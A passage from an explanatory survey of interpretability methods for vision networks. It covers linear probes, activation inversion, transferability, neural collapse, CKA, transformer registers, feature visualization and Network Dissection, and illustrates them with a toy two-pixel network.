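Moving to a hidden layer does not alone make attribution trustworthy. Olah and colleagues estimated a neuron's effect by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which is gradient × input applied further up the network. They acknowledged that current attribution methods might be unreliable, and that the whole idea could be flawed where an output depends on non-linear interactions, because the credit then depends on the path taken from the baseline. They argued that this problem is smaller close to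 the output, and that in their experience attributions from high-level features were much more consistent than attributions from pixels, but they gave no measurements. In the last module of InceptionV1, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so every path gives the same answer. For a middle layer such as mixed4d, which has several modules after it, how much the path matters has to be tested.

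### Heat maps after the turn to hidden layers

Heat maps are still commonly used, including for newer kinds of network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a vision transformer called HiT with saliency maps of its decisions, and checks the maps with Adebayo and colleagues' method. The maps changed considerably when the weights of the network's layers were randomised. The paper takes this as a sign that the model really uses the highlighted regions, but the check can't show this because, as Binder and colleagues pointed out, random dots would also pass.

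Class activation maps are also still common in medical imaging. In 2025, researchers in veterinary radiography were comparing versions of them as explanations for X-ray classifiers. Much as with the retina classifier, the maps appeal because a clinician deciding whether to trust a diagnosis can compare the highlighted area with the visible signs of disease. A list of active channels would help little without a way to tell what each channel detects.

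## How the representation of an image changes from layer to layer

An explanation based on hidden layers is useful only if those layers offer something that the pixels do not. By one standard, they cannot. The network computes every hidden layer from the pixels and nothing else, so no layer can contain information about a photograph that the pixels lack. Information theory expresses this as the data-processing inequality. If Y is the correct label, X is the image and H is the set of activations that the network computes from X, then

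I(Y; H) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I, the mutual information, is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about the other. The same holds between each layer and the next, so information about the label can only stay constant or fall on the way to the output.

Alain and Bengio (2016) address this puzzle in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* by distinguishing between having information and having it in a convenient form. They show a lion as hexadecimal code and as an ordinary picture. The code contains more information, but only the picture would let a person react in time. The last layer of a classifier has a similar limitation because it can only compute weighted sums, so the layers before it have to rearrange the information until weighted sums can separate the classes.

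The two-pixel edge detector is small enough to count the bits. Suppose that its four possible images are equally likely.

| Stage | Information about the image | Information about the label | Best linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels a, b | 2 bits | 1 bit | 3 of 4 correct |
| Hidden neurons h₁, h₂ | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 4 of 4 correct |
| Output h₁ + h₂ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 4 of 4 correct |

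The hidden layer discards half a bit, because it no longer distinguishes all black from all white. The output discards another half a bit, because it no longer shows which side of the edge is bright. The input, hidden layer and output all contain the one bit about the label, but a linear classifier can use all of it only from the hidden layer onwards. A large network may also lose some information about the label, and this loss is acceptable if the remaining information is easier to use.

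### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio measured this rearrangement with linear probes. A probe is a separate linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), that researchers train to predict the labels from the activations h of one layer while the network's own weights stay fixed. Training a linear classifier is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and a poor result is unlikely to be an accident of training. The probe must be linear because a probe of unlimited power could repeat the network's own computation, and by the data-processing inequality it would do at least as well on the pixels as on any later layer.

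The main test used ResNet-50, a convolutional network of 16 blocks trained to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The errors were measured on images outside the training set.

| Part of ResNet-50 | Channels | Probe error, first block | Probe error, last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input pixels | 3 | 99% | – |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
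| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

The comparison puts the early layers at somewhat of a disadvantage. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over all its positions, so the probe on the input received only three numbers and the last probe received 2,048. However, the number of channels can't explain most of the improvement. When it doubled at block 8, the error hardly changed, and over the next five blocks, where it stayed constant, the error fell from 77% to 51%. On Inception v3, where they gave every probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations instead, the error again fell at almost every layer.

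Alain and Bengio were surprised that each earlier layer also brings the classes a little closer to linear separation, because the training objective puts direct pressure only on the last layer to make them linearly separable. They could not fully explain the result.

A probe's result needs a control, since an untrained network also transforms its input. In a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, random weights alone reduced the probe error from 8% to 2%, and the first ReLU brought the largest gain. The two-pixel network shows how this can happen. Before training, it had h₁ = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b) and h₂ = ReLU(−0.3a + 0.4b). A probe that computes 2h₁ + 2.5h₂ gives 1 for both edges, 0 for the black image and 0.85 for the white one. A threshold of 0.9 therefore classifies all four images correctly, even though the network's own output was still wrong.

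On ImageNet, the probes on Inception v3 all had errors of about 100% at the start of training, so their later accuracy was due to learning. On an easy task, a high probe score reported without the score for an untrained network may mostly reflect the network's design.

### What a successful probe leaves open

Even when training has produced the information that a probe reads, the network may not use it. Suppose the two-pixel network had a third hidden neuron, h₃ = ReLU(a + b), connected to the output with a weight of zero. A probe could read the total brightness of the image from h₃ perfectly, but deleting the neuron would not change any output. Unused information is harder to recognise in a large network, because nearly every neuron has some connection to the output. A probe also learns its own weights, which need not match the weights that later layers apply to the same activations. To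 test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output.

A probe can also fail when the information is present. Linear classifiers fail on the two pixels, although these determine the label completely. Failed probes can still help to find faults in a network. Alain and Bengio built a network with 128 hidden layers, too deep to train normally, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then learned to classify digits, and its error gave no sign of a problem, but probes showed that the bypassed half passed on no useful signal.

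### Rebuilding an image from its activations

A probe tests for one property that the researcher has chosen in advance. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, tried to show everything that a layer retains, by looking for an image that produces the same activations. For a target Φ₀, the activations of some photograph at the chosen layer, they minimised

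‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

over images x. The first term measures how far the activations of x are from the target. The second, R, penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the result looking roughly like a photograph. The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step by gradient descent, with the same backward pass that training uses.

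They did this for 100 photographs at each of 20 successive operations in a close copy of AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Reconstructions from the first few layers were almost identical to the photograph. They remained faithful through all five convolutional layers but became blurrier. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers that follow, where neurons no longer have positions, contained parts similar to those of the original but arranged differently. A reconstruction of a flamingo from the last layers showed several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes.

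Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the error of a reconstruction as the distance between its activations and those of the original, expressed as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two different photographs. With the same setting of λ, this error was 25.7% at the fifth convolution and only 8.5% at the last layer, although the pictures from the last layer looked far less like the originals. A low error means that the reconstruction and the original produce nearly the same activations in that layer, even if they look different. In the two-pixel network, a search for an image with the hidden activations (0, 0) could return either the black or the white image, with zero error in both cases.

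The penalty R also affects how the reconstructions look. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reduced it considerably, they found images that matched the activations very well but barely resembled anything natural. Many images that no person would group together can therefore produce nearly the same activations in a late layer, and the penalty favours the natural-looking ones.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct the image. It could recover colours and rough contours from the classifier's higher layers, and even from the predicted class probabilities. This is possible because there are 1,000 probabilities, and even the small ones vary with the photograph. Some of the colour may also come from what the second network learned about typical photographs, such as that bananas are usually yellow. Classifiers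 evidently discard detail gradually and keep some that the label does not require.

As noted earlier, a neuron in a middle layer can in principle depend on the whole photograph. But when Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed images from only the central 5 × 5 positions of a layer, the area that reappeared was sometimes much smaller than the area that could have affected the neurons there.

### General and task-specific layers

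If later layers rearrange information to suit particular classes, they should be less useful for other classes. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tested this by moving layers between networks. They randomly split the 1,000 ImageNet classes into two sets of 500, A and B, each with about 645,000 photographs, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each set. Then they copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the classes in B. If the combined network was as accurate as the original B network, the copied layers were general enough for both sets.

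Accuracy could also fall because the upper layers are retrained from scratch on top of frozen layers that can't adjust to them. To check for this, Yosinski and colleagues also copied and froze the first n layers of the B network itself and retrained its upper layers on B.

The original B network had an accuracy of 62.5%. The first two layers transferred from A with almost no loss, but accuracy declined from the third layer on. The control network, whose classes had not changed, also lost accuracy when the cut came after layers 3 to 6, with the worst results at layers 4 and 5. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neurons in neighbouring middle layers had adapted to each other during joint training, and that retraining the upper layers alone couldn't restore the fit. When the cut came after layer 6 or 7, the control was nearly as good as the original, so most of the loss from transfer there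 came from features specific to the classes in A.

In this experiment, a feature is "general" to the extent that it works for both of two particular sets of classes, and splitting the classes at random makes the sets similar. ImageNet has 13 classes of cats and their wild relatives, so each half contained about six or seven of them. When Yosinski and colleagues put man-made objects in one set and natural ones in the other, the loss of accuracy at the last transferred layer rose from 8 to 25 percentage points. Features transferred between these dissimilar sets were still better than random ones. With random filters in the first three or more layers, accuracy was close to chance, quite unlike the result on handwritten digits, although the researchers noted that other settings might have helped the random network.

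When the copied layers continued learning on B, the final networks were on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the original B network. The control did not show this improvement, so longer training alone does not explain it. The experiment had few runs per layer because one network took nine and a half days to train. The exact layer at which features become specific may well differ in other networks, but in those trained on photographs, the first layer nearly always contains edge and colour detectors, whatever the task.

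### Neural collapse near the output

The specialisation can become extreme in the last hidden layer. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied networks whose training continued after they classified every training image correctly. In this phase, the layer's activations for all training images in a class converge to the class average, a process they named neural collapse.

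The class averages also take up a regular arrangement, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes as maximal separation, and the final-layer weights for each class come to point in the direction of its average. With C classes, and measuring from the centre of all the averages, the averages end up at equal distances from the centre, and the angle between any two of them has a cosine of

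−1 / (C − 1).

For three classes this gives an angle of 120 degrees, like the angle between lines from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. For 1,000 classes the cosine is −1/999, so the directions are nearly perpendicular. Because the weights have the same arrangement, the class with the highest score is also the one whose average is nearest to the image's representation.

With complete collapse, every training photograph of a Labrador would produce the same activations in this layer, and the Labrador average would be as far from the beagle average as from the fire engine average. The activations would identify only the label, with no indication that Labradors and beagles are both dogs.

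Actual networks only approach this state. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the signs of collapse appear before the network has classified all its training images correctly, and then strengthen gradually. It also says the original experiments showed that training into this phase improves accuracy on new images and robustness. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) disputes that the collapse itself explains these benefits. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the activations collapsed for training images but not to the same degree for test images. In several settings, stronger collapse on the training images accompanied worse results on new images or new tasks. Neural collapse therefore describes how a network comes to represent images it has already fitted, and activations in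 the last hidden layer are likely to vary more for new photographs than the theory suggests.

### Measuring how similar two layers are

Probes, reconstructions and transfer each examine one layer at a time. Comparing two layers is harder, because the numbering of channels is arbitrary and the layers may differ in size. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. CKA measures how similar the images are to each other within each layer, then compares those similarities between the two layers, so it does not require matching up their neurons.

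Researchers run the same m images through both layers and write the activations as matrices X and Y, with one row per image. They then compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each of these is an m × m table, in which the entry for images i and j is the inner product of their activations, a measure of how alike the layer makes them. After centring both tables so that every row and column adds up to zero, they calculate

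CKA = ⟨K′, L′⟩ / (‖K′‖ ‖L′‖),

where ⟨K′, L′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K′‖ is the square root of ⟨K′, K′⟩. This is the cosine of an angle between the two tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, and it runs from 0 to 1. Shuffling the neurons, rotating the whole space of activations or multiplying all activations by the same number does not change it. According to *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), CKA could identify corresponding layers in identical networks trained from different random starts, which earlier measures had failed to do.

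In the two-pixel network, the CKA is 0.63 between the pixels and the hidden layer, 0.45 between the hidden layer and the output, and exactly 0 between the pixels and the output, although the pixels determine the output. This form of CKA detects only linear relations, and the presence of an edge in either direction has no linear relation to the brightness of either pixel. A low value therefore shows that two layers arrange the images differently, but not that they contain different information. The directions in which activations vary most dominate the calculation, so two layers can have a high CKA and still differ in a small component that matters to the classification.

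### Transformers and convolutional networks

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used CKA to compare vision transformers with ResNets. They trained most of the networks on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images. In the ResNets, the early layers were similar to each other and so were the late ones, but the two groups differed clearly. In the transformers, similarity was much more uniform, and even distant layers had a lot in common.

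The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The transformer's highest layers weren't much like anything in the ResNet. Raghu and colleagues thought this was probably because those layers mainly work on the summary token, which has no equivalent in a convolutional network.

The lowest layers differ partly because attention can reach across the whole image from the first layer. Raghu and colleagues sorted the first layer's attention heads by the distance over which they gather information. The most local heads produced outputs most similar to those of the early ResNet layers, and similarity fell steadily as the researchers included heads with a longer reach. Local attention still seems to be valuable. When the researchers trained the larger transformers only on the roughly 1.3 million images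 of ImageNet, the early layers did not learn to attend locally, and the networks performed much worse. A convolutional network doesn't have to learn this, because its designers have already limited the size of its windows.

The uniformity across layers comes largely from the running vector, which each attention or MLP step adds to rather than replaces. Raghu and colleagues compared the length of the vector that bypasses each step with the length of what the step adds. In the first half of the transformer, the steps changed the summary token relatively little and the patches more. In the second half this was reversed. They also trained transformers in which one layer lacked the bypass. The layers before and after the missing bypass then had little similarity, and accuracy fell by 4% when it was missing from the middle of the network. This experiment is stronger evidence than the similarity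 scores alone because it changes the suspected cause.

Transformers also retain position better than ResNets. In a transformer's final layer, a patch's vector was most similar to the part of the input image where that patch started, while positions in the last ResNet layer were similar to broad areas of the input. This partly supports interpreting a transformer's patches as places in the photograph, although there are important exceptions.

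Training, as well as architecture, can affect how the representation changes from layer to layer. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) used 5,000 images to compare the layers of two transformers, one trained with class labels and the other, Meta's DINOv2, trained without them. DINOv2 was trained to produce consistent descriptions of different views of the same image. Its representation changed more smoothly through the middle layers than the other transformer's.

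### Patches that no longer describe their place

In large vision transformers, some patch tokens stop representing the part of the image they came from. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied patch tokens whose vectors become exceptionally long. These tokens usually come from redundant areas, such as a plain background, and the network reuses them to collect information about the whole image. Overwriting a patch of empty sky loses little information because the neighbouring patches contain much the same content.

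This makes the layer harder to interpret, because a map of it shows strong activity in places where there is nothing to see. To remedy this, Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input. Like the summary token, registers do not come from any patch. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) explains that they give the network a separate place for these internal computations, so that it depends less on redundant patches. Four registers increase the computation by less than 2%. With registers, the maps that Darcet and colleagues used to find objects became much cleaner in DINOv2 and in DeiT-III, which is trained on labels. The improvement was less striking in OpenCLIP, which learns from captions.

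The function of the registers is still not entirely clear. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) replaced the four registers of a DINOv2 model with a single constructed token. This token affected the other tokens similarly to the original four, with a cosine similarity of 0.834. The paper suggests that registers may mainly serve to hold very large activations. If so, the four tokens need not each store different information about the image.

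### Why the last layer is often not the best

Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the same classes that the network had been trained to predict, so it is perhaps unsurprising that the probes improved steadily up to the last layer. Many current networks are instead encoders, which turn images into representations that other systems use for various tasks, and the most useful layer depends on the task.

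*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of such encoders from Meta. They were trained contrastively, that is, to give an image and its caption similar vectors and to keep these apart from the vectors of other images and captions. The researchers froze the largest version, which has 50 layers, and tested features from successive layers on other tasks. They did the same with DINOv2 and with AIMv2, an encoder trained on captioning. Higher numbers are better for object tracking and for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Depth estimation, which predicts each point's distance from the camera, is measured by its error, so lower numbers are better.

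| Encoder | Tracking | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, best layer | 56.8 (layer 32 of 50) | 41.5 (layer 44) | 0.249 (layer 39) |
| Perception Encoder, last layer | 42.8 | 38.6 | 0.309 |
| DINOv2, best layer | 58.5 (layer 40 of 40) | 48.7 (layer 37) | 0.279 (layer 27) |
| DINOv2, last layer | 58.5 | 48.4 | 0.290 |
| AIMv2, best layer | 54.7 (layer 13 of 24) | 41.6 (layer 20) | 0.311 (layer 16) |
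| AIMv2, last layer | 29.3 | 31.9 | 0.326 |

At layer 39, Perception Encoder had the lowest depth error in the table, although it was never trained on depth. At its last layer, its error was higher than DINOv2's. Performance declined less towards the output on tasks closer to matching images with captions. Bolya and colleagues concluded that the encoder learns general features during training, and that its final layers convert them into a form specific to the training objective.

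They could partly see this conversion happen. Up to layer 32, each patch attended mainly to its surroundings. At layer 33, several background patches abruptly became global tokens, the kind Darcet and colleagues had described, and every other patch attended to them. Tracking was best just before this point. It compared patches directly between video frames, without further training, so it could not benefit from information stored in an unrelated part of the image. Depth and segmentation used a trained readout and were best after the global tokens had appeared.

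Further training can move the useful features to the last layer. Bolya and colleagues trained a copy of the encoder so that its last layer would reproduce the original's layer 41, and also trained it on object outlines from SAM 2.1, a segmentation model. The copy's tracking score was then highest at the last layer, at 61.5. For interpretability, Perception Encoder is a large-scale example of a network whose layers contain information that its output does not make available. Probing layer 39 alone would show that a scene's depth is easy to read there, but not that the network uses depth to match a photograph with its caption.

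In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues made a much broader comparison, with nearly 90,000 evaluations of linear probes on 15 vision transformers and 18 classification datasets. The transformers included DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They averaged the patches and left out the summary token and registers. Their baseline was the running vector after the last layer, where people usually attach a probe.

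Probing elsewhere in the network helped more on harder datasets. For a 307-million-parameter version of DINOv3, the baseline was 99.7% accurate on photographs of flowers, and no other place in the network did better. On Quickdraw, a set of simple drawings, the baseline was 61.0% accurate and the best place was 7 percentage points better. When Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on distorted ones, the best layer moved further from the output as the distortion increased. These gains are upper limits, because the researchers chose the best place for each dataset by its test accuracy.

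In a further experiment, they continued training an encoder on the new dataset. Before this extra training, accuracy rose through the layers and then fell if the dataset was very different from the original training images. Afterwards, it rose all the way to the last layer, as in Alain and Bengio's classifiers. The decline in the last layers therefore seems to depend on the mismatch between the old and new tasks, and is not a fixed property of deep networks.

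Studies of depth and shape also disagree about where such information is easiest to read. In the 24-layer DINOv3-Large, *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) found that a linear readout of depth improved consistently from layer to layer on 100 indoor photographs. By contrast, *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) reports that geometry became harder to read near layer 12 of the self-supervised transformers it examined. Up to layer 11, a probe restricted to eight directions in activation space had done nearly as well as one using all of them. The networks and measurements differ, so the results need not conflict, but they show that no simple rule determines which layer to study for a given property.

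The position of a probe within a layer also matters. Odonnat and colleagues placed probes at eight points in each layer, and in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of encoder and dataset, the best point was in the MLP, just after its non-linear function. The running vector at the end of a layer was best in only 5.9%. The data-processing puzzle therefore also arises within a single layer. For each patch, the network computes the MLP's units from the running vector, so they can't contain any information that the vector lacks, yet a linear classifier usually does better with them. Like the hidden neurons of the two-pixel network, they pass through a non-linear function, which can allow a weighted sum to make a distinction it couldn't make before. Part of the advantage may come from the number of units, since in ViT-Base the MLP gives a probe four times as many numbers per patch as the running vector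 does.

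## What individual neurons detect, from edges to objects

A linear probe can show that some property of an image is easy to read from a layer, but not what the layer's individual neurons respond to. To learn that, researchers find the photographs that excite a neuron most, construct an artificial image that excites it, or compare its activity with the objects people have outlined and labelled in photographs. In this research, a "neuron" of a convolutional network usually means a whole channel, since a channel applies the same detector at every position in the image.

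### The photographs that excite a neuron most

The simplest method is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate a neuron most strongly. Because the neuron may respond to only a small part of a photograph, it helps to show just the patch around the strongest response. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) presents a program that displays the nine strongest patches for any channel, next to artificial images and the channel's live response to webcam video.

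The neuron responds to these patches, but it may be unclear which part of them it is responding to. If all nine show trees against the sky, the neuron could be detecting leaves, the blue above them or the outline between the two. The top nine also leave out weaker responses. A neuron that responds most strongly to dogs may respond moderately to many other furry things, which a viewer would discover only by looking at examples from the whole range of activations.

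### Feature visualization

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue that an artificial image can separate what causes a neuron's response from what merely tends to accompany it. If a neuron detects only leaves, an image constructed to excite it has no need of a sky. The method looks for the image

x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − λR(x)],

where a(x) is the neuron's activation for image x, R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search works like Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions, starting from random noise and changing the pixels step by step, but it tries to raise one activation instead of matching a whole layer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps for each image.

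The choice of a(x) determines what the picture shows. Maximising one neuron at one position gives a single example of its pattern, while maximising the channel over all positions tends to fill the image with copies. For an output class, maximising the score before the softmax gave better pictures than maximising the probability, possibly because the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to lower the other classes' scores.

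Without any constraint, the result is mostly noise, with fine, meaningless patterns that the neuron still responds to strongly. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand the patterns, but suspected that they came partly from pooling and from convolutions that move several pixels at a time, because both produce checkerboards in the gradient.

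One remedy is Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, but it also suppresses real edges. In the two-pixel network, the neuron h₁ = ReLU(a − b) detects an edge that is bright on the left. If the contrast is d = a − b and the penalty is R = (a − b)², weighted by λ, the search maximises d − λd², which is greatest at d = 1/(2λ). A stronger penalty therefore makes the edge fainter. The best image has a contrast of 0.5 when λ = 1 and 0.25 when λ = 2, although the neuron responds most to full contrast.

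Another remedy is to move the image slightly before every step. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted it by up to 16 pixels, enlarged or shrank it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Fine noise that excites the neuron only in one exact alignment then has little effect, whereas a snout is still recognisable. They also described the image as a sum of waves instead of separate pixels, scaled so that coarse and fine patterns changed at comparable rates. This improved the pictures considerably, but they could not tell whether it only sped up the search or also influenced which image it found.

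A third approach uses a second network, trained on real images, to keep the result realistic. Its pictures look the most like photographs, but it may be unclear which details come from the neuron and which from the second network's training.

### One picture is often too few

A neuron may respond to the same thing in several forms. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) gives the example of an output neuron for "grocery store", which must respond to both rows of produce and a shopfront. A search for a single image that strongly activates the neuron may mix the two inappropriately.

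To show such variety, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert produced several images at once and added a term that rewards differences between them. For each image, they computed a table with an entry for each pair of channels: the product of the two channels' activations, summed over all positions. This table describes the image's textures and patterns without recording where they are. The added term is lower when two images have similar tables.

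Generating varied images changed the interpretation of unit 143 in layer mixed4a. A single visualization contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the varied images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur texture seemed a better description. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. However, pushing the images to differ can introduce unrelated details, including eyes.

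The varied images for unit 9 in mixed5a showed several types of ball, while those for unit 55 in mixed4e showed cats, foxes and cars. Neurons like unit 55, which respond to unrelated things, are called polysemantic. They are a problem for any method that gives each neuron one label or picture.

### When the picture misleads

Feature visualization also relies on the neuron treating artificial images much as it treats photographs. A network can break this assumption completely. Suppose that the two-pixel network's dataset contains only black and white pixels, but that the search may use any shade in between. Let T(v) = ReLU(v) − 2·ReLU(v − 0.5), which is 0 for both black and white but 0.5 for middle grey. A new neuron then computes

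n = ReLU(a − b) + 2T(a) + 2T(b).

| Image (a, b) | Edge detector h₁ | New neuron n |
|---|---|---|
| Black, black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| White, black (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Black, white (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| White, white (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Grey, grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 2 |

The new neuron responds to every image in the dataset exactly as the edge detector does. But gradient ascent moves towards uniform grey, so the visualization contains no edge. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels would not help, because uniform grey has the lowest possible penalty. The dataset image that activates the neuron most strongly, however, would correctly show an edge.

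Ordinary training is unlikely to produce exactly this neuron, but someone who wanted to disguise what a network detects could add one like it. Noisy images from unconstrained searches show that ordinary networks also respond strongly to images quite unlike photographs, so researchers need to check a convincing picture against real images.

The researchers who developed these methods recommended such checks from early on. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes comparing InceptionV1's visualizations with photographs from the full range of activations and with varied artificial images. It also mentions avoiding a second network trained on photographs, so that anything in the picture had to come from the neuron itself. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) make a more modest claim for the pictures, comparing a visualization to a variable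 name in a program. It replaces an arbitrary number with something easier to remember, but doesn't capture everything the neuron does. This is a reasonable use, although a visualization can mislead a researcher just as a bad variable name can mislead a programmer.

### Semantic dictionaries

The pictures become more useful when they accompany the activations for a particular photograph. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes a "semantic dictionary", which pairs each activation with a visualization of its neuron and sorts the pairs by the size of the activation. At one position in the layer mixed4d, a photograph produces 528 numbers, and the dictionary lets a user see pictures of what the strongest channels detect, such as a floppy ear, a dog's snout and fur. Repeating this at each position shows how the layer represents the whole photograph, and the picture at each position can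 be scaled to show where the activations are large.

Word labels would be shorter than pictures, but they would lose distinctions. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the droopiness and length of the ear and in what surrounds it. Other detectors may respond to something familiar that has no name. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives the example of the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. However, the dictionary assumes that a neuron means roughly the same thing in every photograph. If the dictionary's picture for unit 55 in mixed4e shows only a cat and the photograph contains a car, the entry would mislead the user about why the unit activated.

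### Network Dissection

Someone still has to interpret the pictures. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the interpretation by treating each channel as if its task were to outline a visual concept. They assembled a dataset, Broden, with 1,197 concepts, including objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of its images have labels for individual pixels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

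The method first finds a threshold for each channel that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, across all positions and images. It enlarges the channel's map to the size of the image and marks the region M above the threshold. It then compares this region with the region L that has a given label, adding up pixels over all images that contain labels of the same type:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.

The score, intersection over union, is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them. A channel counts as a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04, and its label is the concept with the highest score.

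The following example compares two possible labels for a channel on three photographs. All figures are numbers of pixels.

| Photograph | Active region | Dog | Active and dog | Head | Active and head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 3,000 | 600 | 700 | 500 |
| 2 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 3 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,000 | 600 | 1,200 | 500 |

For "dog", the union is 1,000 + 5,000 − 600 = 5,400 pixels, which gives a score of 600/5,400 = 0.11. For "head", the union is 1,000 + 1,200 − 500 = 1,700 pixels, which gives a score of 500/1,700 = 0.29. The channel passes the threshold for both but receives the label "head", although more of its active pixels lie on dogs than on heads. Both the missed head in the second photograph and the false response in the third lower the score.

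The fixed size of the active region also limits the scores for large concepts. If only 0.5% of all pixels are active, a concept that covers more than 12.5% of all pixels can't score above 0.005/0.125 = 0.04, even if every active pixel lies on it. A perfectly reliable sky detector that responds to a small part of each sky might therefore receive no label. A channel also can't receive a label that is not in Broden.

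### How well the labels describe the neurons

To test the labels, Bau, Zhou and colleagues showed people 15 images with a unit's most active patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. The units came from an AlexNet trained to classify scenes such as kitchens and coasts. The test covered only units for which people had previously written a description that raters accepted. Zhou, Bau and colleagues later sorted these units by type in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017).

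| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable units | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| – colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| – texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| – material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| – part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| – object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| – scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Human description accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
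| Automatic label accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Colour and texture detectors make up 96% of the interpretable units in the first layer and 18% in the last, while object detectors rise from 4% to 59%. The automatic labels were worst in the first layer, where Broden often lacked a suitable word, and they were never as good as the human descriptions. Even the 71% figure for conv5 applies only to its interpretable units, so it corresponds to about 138 of the layer's 256 units.

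The test is also fairly lenient. A phrase can describe a neuron's strongest patches without helping anyone predict how the neuron will respond to other photographs. "Dog" would describe a fur detector's top patches quite well but give the wrong prediction for the spoon. In a stricter test, people would see an explanation of a neuron and predict which of two new photographs activates it more.

Some disagreements between human raters and Network Dissection are easy to understand. Raters described one unit as detecting horizontal lines, while Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk". In InceptionV1's mixed3b, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues found many units that looked like curve or boundary detectors but that the method had weakly matched to objects unlikely to be recognisable so early in the network. It had labelled unit 372 as a cat detector, for example, but the unit seemed to detect whiskers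 pointing left.

### Whether single neurons are the right place to look

A neuron's label would mean little if arbitrary combinations of neurons were just as easy to label, and work by Szegedy and others in 2013 had suggested that they were. Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation Q to the 256 activations f at each position of AlexNet's conv5 layer. Each number in the result, r = Qf, is a mixture of the original activations. The rotation loses no information and the next layer can undo it, so the network can classify as well as before.

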